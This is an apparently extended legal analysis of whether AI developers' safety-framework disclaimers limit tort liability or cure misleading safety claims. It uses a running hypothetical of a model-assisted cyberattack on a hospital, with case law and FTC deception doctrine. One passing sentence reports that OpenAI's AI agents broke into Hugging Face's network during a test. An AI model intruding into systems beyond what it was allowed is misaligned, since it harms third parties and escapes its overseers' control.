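Police departments have used such clauses for at least 25 years. The St. Joseph Police Department's *Disclaimer Statement* (2000), from Missouri, states that the department's manual is for internal use and does not create "a higher standard of safety or care" for use as evidence when third parties sue. The Texas Police Chiefs Association's *General Order 200* (2025), a sample code of conduct, contains almost the same wording.

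The City of Stanley (2021), in Wisconsin, went further, writing in its police manual that applying the directives involves "a looser evidentiary standard" and leads to findings "inadmissible in a court of law". The sentence is garbled and may cover only the department's disciplinary findings, but either way a city cannot decide what evidence a court will admit.

Doctors' organizations use similar language. The American College of Radiology's *Practice Guideline on the Physician Expert Witness in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2012) calls the college's guidelines an educational tool that is not intended, and should not be used, "to establish a legal standard of care." It also cautions against using them in litigation.

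### How courts have responded

No court appears to have ruled on the St. Joseph wording, but the Iowa Supreme Court gave weight to the radiologists' clause in *Iowa Medical Society v. Iowa Board of Nursing* (2013), according to a footnote in another American College of Radiology document. The case was about who may perform fluoroscopy, which produces moving X-ray images. The court refused to find that one of the college's technical standards set a national standard on this question, because the college had described its standards as educational and not as a legal standard of care. But the court was not deciding whether jurors could see the document in a negligence case.

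The college also cites *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), an Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called medical organizations' guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed or the standard of care". The two decisions are compatible, since a document that does not set the standard can still help jurors work out what reasonable care required.

The California Supreme Court has refused to let a public body's description of its own rules keep them from a jury. In 1962, a Los Angeles police officer responding to a suspected bank robbery drove into an intersection, apparently against a red light, and fatally injured Arthur Dillenbeck in a collision. Under police training bulletins, officers going against a signal were to slow to about 15 miles per hour at blind intersections, and several witnesses put the officer's speed at 40 to 60. The city argued that the bulletins were merely informative.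 Tobriner (1968), in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, held that the jury should have seen some of them. The test was whether a directive showed specifically how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency, regardless of whether the employer called it a rule. The city made its argument in court rather than in the bulletins themselves, but the same reasoning would apply to a printed clause.

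### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Defense lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law recommend arguing first that an internal policy is irrelevant and then that it is too prejudicial, and finally asking the judge to limit how jurors may use it. A clause saying that the policy does not set the standard of care would not help much with the first two arguments.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. Most frameworks would pass this test. Tobriner explained that an employer's safety rules reflect "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". That judgment is just as informative if the employer adds that it never meant the rules to set a legal standard.

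Qualifiers do not make a rule irrelevant either. Tobriner cited cases in which California courts admitted one railway rule about slowing down a "sufficient" distance before a crossing and another about posting a worker at the back of a train "when practicable". But he also noted that a rule is inadmissible if it is so general that it merely restates the duty of care, because it does not help jurors. A developer that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could use this point to exclude the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required. Vague wording would then protect the developer better than a disclaimer. The hospital could still offer other parts of the framework, such as the cyberattack threshold, to prove that the developer foresaw the danger.

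Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The word "substantially" favors admission, and evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts the developer's case. The main danger is that jurors will treat the framework as law.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) explains that formal standards often raise this problem because they look authoritative. It mentions *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, in which an Ohio court did not let the defendant use a hammer standard to argue that someone had misused its product, because jurors might have thought the standard bound the user. In the 107 cases Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, which they acknowledge are not a comprehensive sample, courts almost never treated compliance with a standard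 as conclusive and rarely treated noncompliance as enough by itself. They expect AI standards to enter lawsuits mainly as evidence too.

A clause saying that the framework does not set the standard of care could make a judge less likely to exclude the framework from evidence. Jurors who read the clause are less likely to mistake the framework for the law, so the judge has less reason to keep it from them.

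### Limiting instructions

Judges can also reduce the danger that jurors will mistake a defendant's rules for the legal standard by telling them what they may use the evidence for. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 105, a judge who admits evidence for one purpose but not another must give this instruction if a party asks in time. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick*, a Florida decision posted by Hall Approved, the court quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who wrote that jurors may learn from a defendant's rules but that treating those rules as the legal test would "abandon the standard set by the substantive law".

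The wording varies by state. In *Baltimore v. Hart* (2006), Maryland's highest court approved an instruction that jurors could use a police order to decide whether an officer had acted reasonably, but that the order "in and of itself is not evidence of negligence". In *Wright*, by contrast, the Indiana court accepted that jurors could consider violations of the store's manual along with the other evidence.

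A company can get a jury instruction that its internal policies do not set the standard of care, even if the policies contain no disclaimer. USLAW's *Internal Policies the Manage Risk Without Raising Standards of Care* describes *Mayo v. Publix* (1997), in which a man sued a Florida supermarket after falling from a scale. The appeals court held that a company's internal policies are admissible if relevant, but that the company is entitled to such an instruction.

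A plaintiff can lose a verdict because the judge left out the instruction. According to FindLaw's *Foster v. Suffolk County Police Department*, a New York jury awarded $1.5 million after a driver fleeing the police killed another motorist, and it put 15% of the fault on the pursuing officer. In 2021 an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had admitted the department's pursuit rules without a limiting instruction. The rules were stricter than the law, under which the officer was liable only for reckless disregard of others' safety. The court repeated New York's rule that stricter internal policies cannot be admitted to prove a violation of the legal standard, but it indicated that jurors could have considered the department's rules as "some evidence of recklessness along with other factors". New York's rule may therefore keep out less evidence than it appears to.

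In the hospital's case, a fair instruction would tell jurors that neither breaking nor following the framework automatically decides whether there was negligence. The hospital should want this instruction too, because without it an appeals court could overturn a verdict in its favor.

### What California did for public bodies

A legislature can change the legal effect of a policy in ways that a private author cannot. California's did so after a police shooting case. In 1972, a Long Beach officer responding to a mistaken burglary report shot and killed Roland Peterson, who was running from his own apartment. The department's manual allowed officers to shoot a fleeing suspect only in much narrower circumstances. The trial judge found that the manual was a guideline and not a minimum standard of care.

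In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach*, the California Supreme Court reversed that decision by 4–3 (Newman, 1979). Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, courts presume that people failed to take due care if they violated a statute, ordinance or public body's regulation. The presumption applies only if the violation caused the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Newman's majority opinion held that the manual was a regulation. It rejected the "mere guidelines" label because the department had written the relevant section as commands, such as "An officer shall not discharge a firearm".

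The legislature later removed this presumption for most government manuals. Under section 669.1 (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025), a state or local government's manual does not count as a regulation for this purpose unless the government has formally adopted it as law. But the legislature stated that the section affects only the presumption, not whether a manual is admissible.

In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), an officer had directed a driver to stop in the center median of a freeway, where a truck hit the car and severely injured the people inside. The patrol's safety manual expressed a strong preference for stopping cars on the right shoulder. The California Supreme Court held that the manual could not set the standard of care, but that jurors could consider it when deciding whether the officer was negligent. It added that the legislature could go further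 by granting immunity or prescribing a standard itself.

A police chief could not have done this with a disclaimer, because the legislature's rule binds every California court and every injured person, including people who never saw the manual. But the legislature did not make manuals inadmissible.

Section 669.1 does not cover private companies, which rarely need it because a company's policy is not a public body's regulation. Under SB 53, however, the presumption in section 669 could apply if a court treated a developer's breach of its own framework as a violation of the Act. A clause in the framework could not remove that presumption. The developer would have to rebut it by proving that it did what a prudent company trying to obey the law would have done.

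### Should courts honor these clauses?

The main argument for honoring the clauses is that companies should be free to aim above the legal minimum without increasing their liability. JD Supra describes *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006), in which a patron tripped over a child sitting in a theater aisle. The theater's policy was to check its aisles every 15 to 20 minutes, which the New York court considered more than the law required. If the policy had set the legal standard, the theater would have been worse off than a competitor with no such policy.

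Other judges have shared the concern in *Wright* that liability would discourage useful rules. In a Florida case against Publix, which the legal website Hall Approved reproduces, the trial judge feared that stores would "simply erase" their safety policies. Justice Brown, dissenting in *Lugtu*, predicted that agencies would "discard or sanitize" their manuals. An FBI bulletin article, *Liability Implications of Departmental Policy Violations*, makes a similar argument about police departments that want stricter limits on deadly force than the law sets.

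In *Peterson*, the American Civil Liberties Union supported the dead man's parents but asked the court not to base liability on a departmental rule alone. That argument supports a law like section 669.1, which removes the presumption of negligence, but it does not show that jurors should never see the rule.

The argument against honoring these clauses is that they would let a company judge its own conduct. If a disclaimer could keep a policy out of evidence, every company would add one, including those whose policies required only ordinary care. Jurors would also lose valuable evidence. Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant’s written policies and procedures* quotes California's Justice Mosk, who thought a hospital's policies could be more reliable than expert testimony. A hospital writes its policies in advance to guide treatment, while an expert may be justifying past conduct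 for a lawsuit.

Tobriner doubted that admitting safety rules would deter employers from writing them, because the rules prevent accidents and so almost certainly reduce an employer's total liability. That argument is weaker for published frameworks, since a developer can give its staff strict instructions and publish something vaguer. But Tobriner also pointed out that an employer can tell jurors it wrote a rule out of "an excess of caution". This largely answers the fairness argument, because a developer that set itself a stricter standard than the law requires can prove it without a general power to exclude its framework from evidence.

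### A clause for an AI framework

Suppose the developer in the hospital example had promised that its model would refuse at least 95% of the requests in its misuse test. It could add this clause:

> This framework does not define the care the law requires. We set our target at 95%, above the 85% we consider adequate, because our test may not cover every type of attack.

The first sentence would probably achieve little. The judge could use its wording in a limiting instruction, and it might carry more weight in California, because Tobriner treated an employer's safety rules as an implied admission that due care requires what they prescribe, and the developer would have expressly denied this. But he also held that jurors may treat an employee's violation of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness, whatever the employer thought the law required. The sentence would therefore be little help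 if an engineer had skipped a mandatory test.

The second sentence would be more useful, because the developer would have given a specific reason before any dispute. If the model scored 88%, the developer could argue that it had missed only its own safety margin. In New York, it could also argue that the 95% target was stricter than the law required. The court would not have to accept the developer's view that 85% was adequate, and the hospital's experts could testify that a careful developer would have required 97%.

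The explanation could also hurt the developer. If the model had scored 80%, the hospital would point out that the developer had released it below the level the developer itself considered adequate. Under *Wright*, the developer could object that its opinion of adequate care was irrelevant, but a California court might admit the statement against it. Even if the model had scored 96%, the hospital could use the clause to show that the developer knew its test might miss some attacks.

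## Can a disclaimer remove duties owed to people who never agreed to it?

A disclaimer cannot normally remove a duty of care that a developer owes to a stranger, because only the stranger can give up the right to sue. The exception is a duty that exists only because the developer volunteered to protect people. The developer's own words help determine how much protection it volunteered, so a disclaimer can narrow or eliminate this duty. The hospital's case therefore depends heavily on whether a court thinks the developer created a danger by releasing its model or merely failed to stop a crime.

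### Why a waiver needs consent

People can give up negligence claims in advance. Under section 496B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, someone who expressly agrees to accept the risk of another person's negligence cannot recover for the resulting harm, unless the agreement violates public policy. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on apportionment of liability also requires a contract made by the victim. Simons (2002) points out in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* that people can make such a contract by conduct as well as in express words, and that it can cover a danger the victim never thought of.

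A disclaimer removes a duty owed to the victim only if the victim agreed to it. Some gravel trucks carry a sign that reads "Not responsible for broken windshields." The sign may persuade other drivers to keep their distance, but they don't agree to anything by reading it, and the truck's owner still has to secure the load. If such a sign could remove that duty, any company could cancel its duties to the public by posting one.

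The developer might argue instead that the hospital accepted the risk without a contract. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), a plaintiff who "voluntarily assumes a risk" of someone's negligence cannot recover damages. Simons discusses a 1929 case in which New York's highest court rejected a claim by a man who fractured his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island with no handrail. He had chosen to join other riders who were tumbling about. A hospital that reads about AI-assisted cyberattacks in a developer's framework makes no comparable choice, since it could avoid the danger only by giving up its computer network. Many states have also stopped treating this kind of assumption of risk as a separate defense and instead reduce the victim's damages if the victim was partly at fault.

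A notice can reduce the damages the developer owes if it works as a warning. Suppose the developer told hospitals in March that criminals were using its model to exploit a specific software flaw, and that a free patch was available. If a hospital did nothing and attackers used that flaw in June, a jury might put 20% of the fault on the hospital and cut a $10 million award to $8 million. But a hospital is not careless if it ignores a statement such as "We accept no liability for misuse", because the statement gives it nothing to act on.

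### Why a website notice gives a stranger nothing to accept

Even a company's own customers may not be bound by a notice they never accepted. LexPlug's *Klar v. H. & M. Parcel Room, Inc* describes a parcel room that printed a limit on its liability on the check it gave a customer. The court refused to enforce the limit because the company had not called the customer's attention to it. A dissenting judge thought the notice was sufficient because the word "Contract" appeared on the check several times.

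Some businesses ask for a clearer sign of agreement. Skiers at Mount Sunapee had to peel their lift tickets off a backing before wearing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The backing showed a stop sign and the words "YOU ARE RELEASING THIS SKI AREA FROM LIABILITY". The ski area could at least argue that a skier who peeled off the ticket had accepted those terms to ski.

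The hospital receives nothing from the developer and does nothing in response to the developer's website. Suppose the framework included the sentence "Anyone affected by our models accepts the risk of misuse." The hospital would have kept treating patients whether or not it had read that sentence, so its conduct cannot show that it agreed. The attackers may have clicked "I agree" when they opened their account, but they cannot give up the hospital's claims.

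### Why even consent can fail

In 1956, the UCLA Medical Center, a charitable research hospital, admitted Hugo Tunkl on condition that he sign a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain and under sedation, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. The California Supreme Court unanimously held in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1963) that the release was void anyway because it affected the public interest. The court did not object to voluntary deals in which one side accepts a risk for a price. But a patient who needs treatment cannot bargain over an admission form, so Tunkl had not really agreed to take the risk.

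The hospital also argued that the law should excuse it from the usual duty of care because research involves treatments that have no fixed standards yet. AI developers could make the same argument. Tobriner answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect the experimental nature of the treatment.

Courts disagree about less essential services. Gregory Hanks injured his foot while snowtubing in Connecticut, after signing a release that mentioned the operator's negligence three times in capital letters. In *Hanks v. Powder Ridge Restaurant Corporation* (Sullivan, 2005), the court found the release clear but refused to enforce it on public policy grounds. Gina Stelluti fell in a New Jersey gym on the day she joined, when the handlebars came off her exercise bike. In *Stelluti v. Casapenn Enterprises, LLC* (LaVecchia, 2010), the court enforced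 her waiver, partly because she could have gone to another gym, but only for ordinary negligence, not reckless conduct.

A release may also fail because of the kind of duty the defendant broke. In *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2025), a cyclist suffered a brain injury when he hit a pothole on a charity training ride. He had signed a release that morning covering negligence by the organizers and by public bodies. The California Supreme Court held that the release could not protect Oakland from a claim that the city had broken a statutory duty to keep its roads safe.

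All four plaintiffs had signed a document. A developer that relies on a notice the hospital never signed is in a much weaker position than the defendants in those cases.

### When a duty comes only from an undertaking

The law does not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create. A passer-by need not rescue a drowning swimmer, but one who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies a similar rule to someone who provides a service to one person that is necessary to protect another. If the provider is careless and the third party suffers physical harm, the provider is liable in three situations:

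- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim.
- The victim, or the person receiving the service, relied on it.

The Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm keeps much the same rule in section 42, which covers harm to the person who receives the service, and section 43, which covers harm to third parties. Under both, carelessness counts as increasing the risk only if the danger ends up greater than it would have been without any service.

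Suppose a developer, with no duty to do so, starts a free service that warns hospitals when it learns that criminals plan to attack them with a rival's model. It writes, "We send alerts on weekdays only, and you should not rely on them in place of your own monitoring." A hospital attacked on a Sunday would have a poor claim, because the developer never undertook to send weekend alerts and had told hospitals not to rely on its alerts alone. These words count even if the hospital never agreed to them, because they describe the service and do not require the hospital to give anything up.

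A disclaimer has limits even here. If the developer carelessly told the hospital that an attack was over, and staff then reconnected their computers too early, the service would have left the hospital worse off. A general disclaimer of responsibility for errors would probably not excuse this, though a prominent instruction to verify every alert might. The developer could also contradict its disclaimer by its conduct. If it had sent weekend alerts for a year, the hospital could argue that the developer had undertaken to provide them.

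### Does releasing a model create the risk?

Under section 7 of the same volume of the Restatement (Third), people ordinarily have a duty of reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under section 37, people who did not create the risk have no duty unless an exception applies, such as the one for undertakings. A developer whose model helps criminals attack a hospital would want a court to apply section 37, because its disclaimer would then matter much more.

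The developer would argue that the criminals created the danger and that its safeguards were a voluntary attempt to reduce it. The hospital would answer that the developer built a tool that could attack computer networks and chose to let the public use it. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's wrongdoing, so the criminals' role does not automatically make this a failure-to-rescue case.

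The hospital has the better argument. Fitting working brakes is part of selling cars with reasonable care, not a service the carmaker volunteers to pedestrians. The carmaker could not avoid liability for defective brakes by announcing that it owed pedestrians nothing. Safeguards against misuse have a similar role if a model would be unreasonably dangerous without them.

The facts of the release could strengthen or weaken this argument. If the attackers used the model through the developer's own website, the developer's computers produced the attack code, which makes it hard to portray the company as a bystander. If they downloaded the model and ran it themselves, the developer's only act was releasing the model, but it still chose to do so. The developer's position is strongest if equally capable models were already free to download, because its release might then have added almost no risk.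 The developer could not blame a criminal if its own AI agents had broken into the hospital's network during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Courts could still side with the developer, as some have with gun makers. But van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have recently heard claims against other manufacturers for failing to build in safeguards against misuse. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts have only recently begun hearing the first major group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models. Several of these, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, concern harm to a chatbot's own users, so they may not settle what a developer owes to strangers.

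### The hospital's two routes

Suppose the attack ruined $4 million of the hospital's equipment, and the shutdown cost it another $6 million in revenue. The disclaimer in the developer's framework reads, "We owe no duty to anyone harmed by misuse of our models."

The hospital would mainly claim that the developer was careless in releasing the model. If the court agrees that the release created a risk, the law imposes the duty and the disclaimer does not remove it. The hospital would still need experts to show that a reasonable developer would have added stronger safeguards or delayed the release, and that this would probably have prevented the attack. The disclaimer might help the hospital prove that the attack was foreseeable, because the developer specifically mentioned victims of misuse in it.

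The hospital could recover for the equipment, and probably for revenue it lost because the equipment was out of action. It would have more trouble recovering revenue it would have lost even if nothing had broken. Ramakrishnan proposes changing the law so that courts allow more claims for economic harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That change could help a hospital that a model had hacked, and the disclaimer would be no obstacle to it.

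If the court decided that the developer had not created the risk, the hospital would have to prove an undertaking, and the disclaimer would be a much more serious problem.

| Basis for the duty | What the hospital would have to show | Likely effect of the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Increased risk | The safeguards, carelessly run, left it in more danger than no safeguards would have | Small, because the developer made matters worse |
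| Someone else's duty | The developer had taken over protection that another company, such as a security contractor, owed the hospital | Moderate, as evidence that the developer never took it over |
| Reliance | The hospital, or whoever received the service, depended on the safeguards | Large, because the developer had warned people not to expect protection |

On these facts the hospital would probably fail on all three, even without the disclaimer. Weak safeguards are usually no worse than none, and no contractor had handed its work to the developer. The hospital had also not relied on the framework and may never have read it. The developer could also deny providing a service to anyone, since it ran the safeguards on its own product. It could cite *Doe*, in which Wal-Mart's right to inspect factories created no duty to their workers.

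The hospital would have a stronger case if someone else had relied on the developer. Suppose the developer had told a national hospital association that it watched for attacks on hospitals day and night, and the association had then closed its own monitoring service. The hospital could argue that it lost real protection because of that assurance. The developer would point to the disclaimer on its website, but a jury would probably give more weight to a direct, specific assurance than to a general disclaimer the association might never have seen.

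### If the hospital is a customer

Now suppose the hospital pays for the same model to summarize medical records. This time the developer has the hospital's consent, because when the hospital opened its account, it accepted terms of service that included this sentence: "You release us from all claims arising from your use of the service, including claims that we were negligent."

The first dispute would be about what the release covers. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 451. Affirmative Defense*, a standard jury instruction on contractual assumption of risk, cites a decision that a valid release protects a defendant only against risks within the release's scope. The release would cover a claim that the model deleted the hospital's records, because that claim would arise from the hospital's own use. But if criminals attacked the hospital through their own account, the claim would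 arise from their use, and the hospital could argue that it was suing as a stranger, even though it was also a customer. A developer could try to prevent this by writing "all claims arising from our models, whoever uses them", although judges tend to read such clauses narrowly.

If the release does cover the attack, a California court would next consider the six features that Tobriner identified in *Tunkl*. A release can be invalid even if only some of them are present.

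| Feature that counts against a release | How it applies to the hospital's subscription |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes, since SB 53 already regulates large developers |
| The service is important and, for some people, a practical necessity | Debatable, but stronger if patient care depends on the model |
| The company offers the service to anyone who qualifies | Usually yes |
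| The company has a decisive bargaining advantage | Weak if the hospital could choose another developer |
| The terms are standard, and the customer cannot pay more for protection | Yes for online terms, but not for a negotiated contract |
| The customer's person or property is under the company's control | Partly, if the developer stores the hospital's data |

A court would probably enforce the release of ordinary negligence against a hospital with its own lawyers and several developers to choose from. Courts often hold businesses to such terms. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2019), for example, upheld a clause that limited a nursing facility's recovery to $1,000 under a $28,760 contract for fire sprinklers. An individual patient using a medical chatbot would have a better argument against the release under *Tunkl*.

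The release would not protect the developer from every claim. The California Supreme Court noted in *Whitehead* that the vast majority of states refuse to enforce releases of liability for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from reasonable care. If executives had launched the model after their own staff told them its safeguards did not work, the hospital could argue that they were grossly negligent and that the release does not bar its claim.

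The hospital might also cite *Whitehead* and argue that the developer had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The hospital would have to show that its claim rested on a statutory duty meant to protect public safety, which would be difficult because SB 53 is aimed at far larger disasters. Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, reports that Justice Kruger wrote separately in *Whitehead* to stress that some releases remain valid even when liability rests partly on a statute.

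Patients harmed in the attack could still sue the developer, because the hospital could not sign away their claims. According to Recreation Law, a legal website, a release bars only the claims of the person who signed it, although a spouse's claim may also fail if it derives from the signer's. The patients would be suing over their own injuries, so their claims would not depend on the hospital's. The developer's terms might, however, require the hospital to indemnify it, meaning to cover the cost of other people's claims. If a court enforced that clause, the patients could still sue the developer, but the hospital would ultimately pay.

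## Do disclaimers cure a misleading public claim about safety?

A disclaimer cures a misleading claim only if it changes what an ordinary reader understands from the whole message. If a developer promises safety in its advertising but puts the exceptions deep in a long framework, those exceptions will often fail to protect it, even if they are accurate. But deception law mainly protects buyers, and a developer can argue that its customers neither read the framework nor care what is in it.

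### The FTC's three-part test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency. The Act it enforces prohibits "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define them. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three requirements:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers could be misled even though they are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
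3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company acted in bad faith or that anyone was actually deceived. It is enough that the claim would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

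That last rule makes ambiguous wording risky. The ambiguity that OpenAI conceded in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might help it deny that it broke a commitment, but would not help in a deception case if customers reasonably understood the framework to require the disputed safeguards and cared about them.

### Why accurate fine print can fail

In the Ninth Circuit case *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), a group of companies had mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access. Most contained a $3.50 check attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back stated that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed or deposited one, and the companies then charged them $19.95 or $29.95 a month on their phone bills. Fewer than 1% of these customers ever logged on.

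The small print was true, but the court held that the mailing was deceptive because it gave the net impression of a refund. In a survey the companies commissioned, 87.9% of 256 people who read the back of the check understood it. The court gave the survey little weight because it had not tested whether people would notice the text without being shown it. A developer would have the same problem if it proved only that customers could understand page 34 of its framework once someone pointed it out.

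The trial court had ordered about $17.7 million in refunds and held one of the owners, Ian Eisenberg, personally liable because he controlled the companies and knew that customers were confused. The FTC could not get the money this way today, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency had used does not authorize such awards.

A claim can also mislead when every word is true. In the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), Kraft had advertised that it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk, and linked this to the calcium children need. Processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium, so consumers could easily overestimate how much a slice contained. Kraft later added in small type that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The FTC's administrative judge found this disclosure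 too inconspicuous and confusing to correct the impression, and the court enforced the agency's order against the ads.

Kraft complained that the FTC had interpreted the ads itself instead of relying on consumer surveys. It warned that advertisers who could not predict the agency's interpretation would switch to soft "feel good" ads. The court thought the argument might have some merit as policy, but held that the FTC needs no survey when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the ad. AI developers might do what Kraft predicted and replace test results with statements about how much they care about safety.

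### What makes a qualification effective

A qualification must be legible and understandable, and it must reach people before the main claim misleads them. According to the FTC, a company may break the law if its first contact with a buyer is deceptive, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A developer therefore cannot count on its terms of service to correct a misleading claim on its home page.

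How prominent a qualification must be depends on how much it changes the claim. In a case against Litton Industries, the FTC accepted fine print for a minor detail about a survey of service technicians, but not for the fact that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized, which undermined the whole result. In another case, text below a headline was enough because people had to read it to enter the contest the company was advertising. The makers of Listerine conceded that the mouthwash was not certain to prevent colds, but they went on to promise fewer colds, so the concession did not correct the false message.

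Suppose the developer in the hospital example advertises its model to clinics on a product page that links to its 40-page framework. On page 34, the framework allows executives to release a model that has failed its safety tests, and they have done so twice.

| Claim on the product page | Qualification | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "We never release a model that fails our safety tests." | The clause on page 34 | Deceptive, because the clause contradicts the claim and few readers would find it |
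| "We test every model before release." | The next sentence, in the same type: "Executives have approved two models that failed." | Probably not deceptive |
| "Our model refused 96% of harmful requests in testing." | A footnote giving the version of the test | Probably not deceptive, because the detail is minor |
| "Our model refused 96% of harmful requests in testing." | A footnote explaining that the test left out cyberattacks | Probably deceptive if clinics would assume that it covered them |

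The first claim would be harder to judge if the executives had never used their power to make exceptions. The developer could say that it had kept its word so far. A regulator could reply that by saying "never", the developer had also told clinics something about the future while remaining free to do the opposite. The developer would face less legal risk if it said on the product page that executives could make exceptions.

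The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A large hospital chain whose lawyers review safety policies might be expected to find a disclaimer on page 34, but a teenager using a chatbot would not.

### Where puffery ends

The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably puffery, much like the statements about integrity behind the investors' failed claim in *Cigna*. But context can turn a boast into a claim. The FTC rejected the puffery defense of a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

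Opinions can be deceptive if the company does not honestly hold them, or if consumers reasonably take them to imply facts. Objective claims usually imply that the company has evidence for them. If a developer advertised that its model was "safe for hospital use" without having tested it for that use, the claim would be deceptive even if the model turned out to be safe. The FTC is particularly strict about safety claims, and in a case against Firestone it said it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in them.

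Vague words are not automatically puffery either. The FTC found that a mail-order company acted deceptively by repeatedly failing to meet its guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery, even though the guarantee did not specify a number of days. "Appropriate safeguards" is vaguer, but a customer could still reasonably infer that the developer has some safeguards and has considered whether they are good enough. If neither is true, the vagueness of "appropriate" would not prevent the claim from being deceptive.

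### Anthropic's old pledge to pause

Anthropic's former commitment to pause is a harder case than a false advertisement. When the company dropped it in 2026, Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause on its own under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

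A regulator alleging deception would quote Karnofsky to show that reasonable people could misread the policy. Karnofsky wrote that his views were his own, but a federal court would probably admit them against Anthropic because working on the policy was his job. California's narrower rule on employees' statements might keep them out of a state court. The regulator could also look beyond the policy's text. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

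Anthropic would have a good defense. It disclosed in the policy that it could revise it, and most readers know that companies update their policies. A promise also does not become false just because the company later changes its mind. A regulator would have to show that Anthropic had misrepresented how firm the pledge was while it was still in force. The regulator might point out that Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that Anthropic published a version that still contained the pledge during that time. But one employee's advocacy does not prove that the company had already decided to abandon the pledge.

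The regulator would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of it. That is evidence that the pledge was important to those people, but the FTC's test concerns choices about products and services, and a business buying a coding assistant may never have heard of the pledge.

### Is a framework addressed to consumers?

Developers may argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate and is not advertising. This matters because the First Amendment protects some false statements in political debate, but not false or misleading commercial speech. The FTC's powers are also limited to commercial speech, and a later policy statement (FTC, 2016) applies only to commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate.

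The leading California case is about statements Nike made to defend its conduct. From 1996, news reports and campaigners alleged that workers in the Asian factories that made Nike's products were underpaid, abused and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and were protected from abuse. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these statements were false.

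In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech. The court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, was addressing people who bought them, and was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. One of its executives had written to a newspaper that consumers "want to know they support companies with good products and practices". The court did not decide whether the statements were false. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling, so the California decision stands.

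A framework meets two parts of this test fairly easily, since the developer sells access to its models and the framework describes how it tests and protects them. The intended audience is more debatable. Few customers read frameworks, but the California judges also counted reporters and reviewers who are likely to pass a message on to buyers as part of the audience. The developer's purpose matters too. OpenAI could say that it published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law rather than to sell anything. That would be harder to say of a voluntary policy that a company's sales staff send to worried customers. Putting ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document may therefore increase a developer's exposure under consumer law while reducing it under SB 53, although SB 53 also separately bars certain false statements.

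Much of what developers write about safety would remain fully protected speech. Nike was free to argue about globalization and the standards companies should follow abroad, and Anthropic is free to recommend safeguards for the whole industry. But a developer cannot protect a false statement about its own tests by surrounding it with policy opinions.

### Does it affect customers' choices?

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. A developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that customers care about their own safety, while most of a framework is about dangers to other people. For example, a clinic that wants a model to summarize medical records may not ask whether criminals could use it to attack a hospital.

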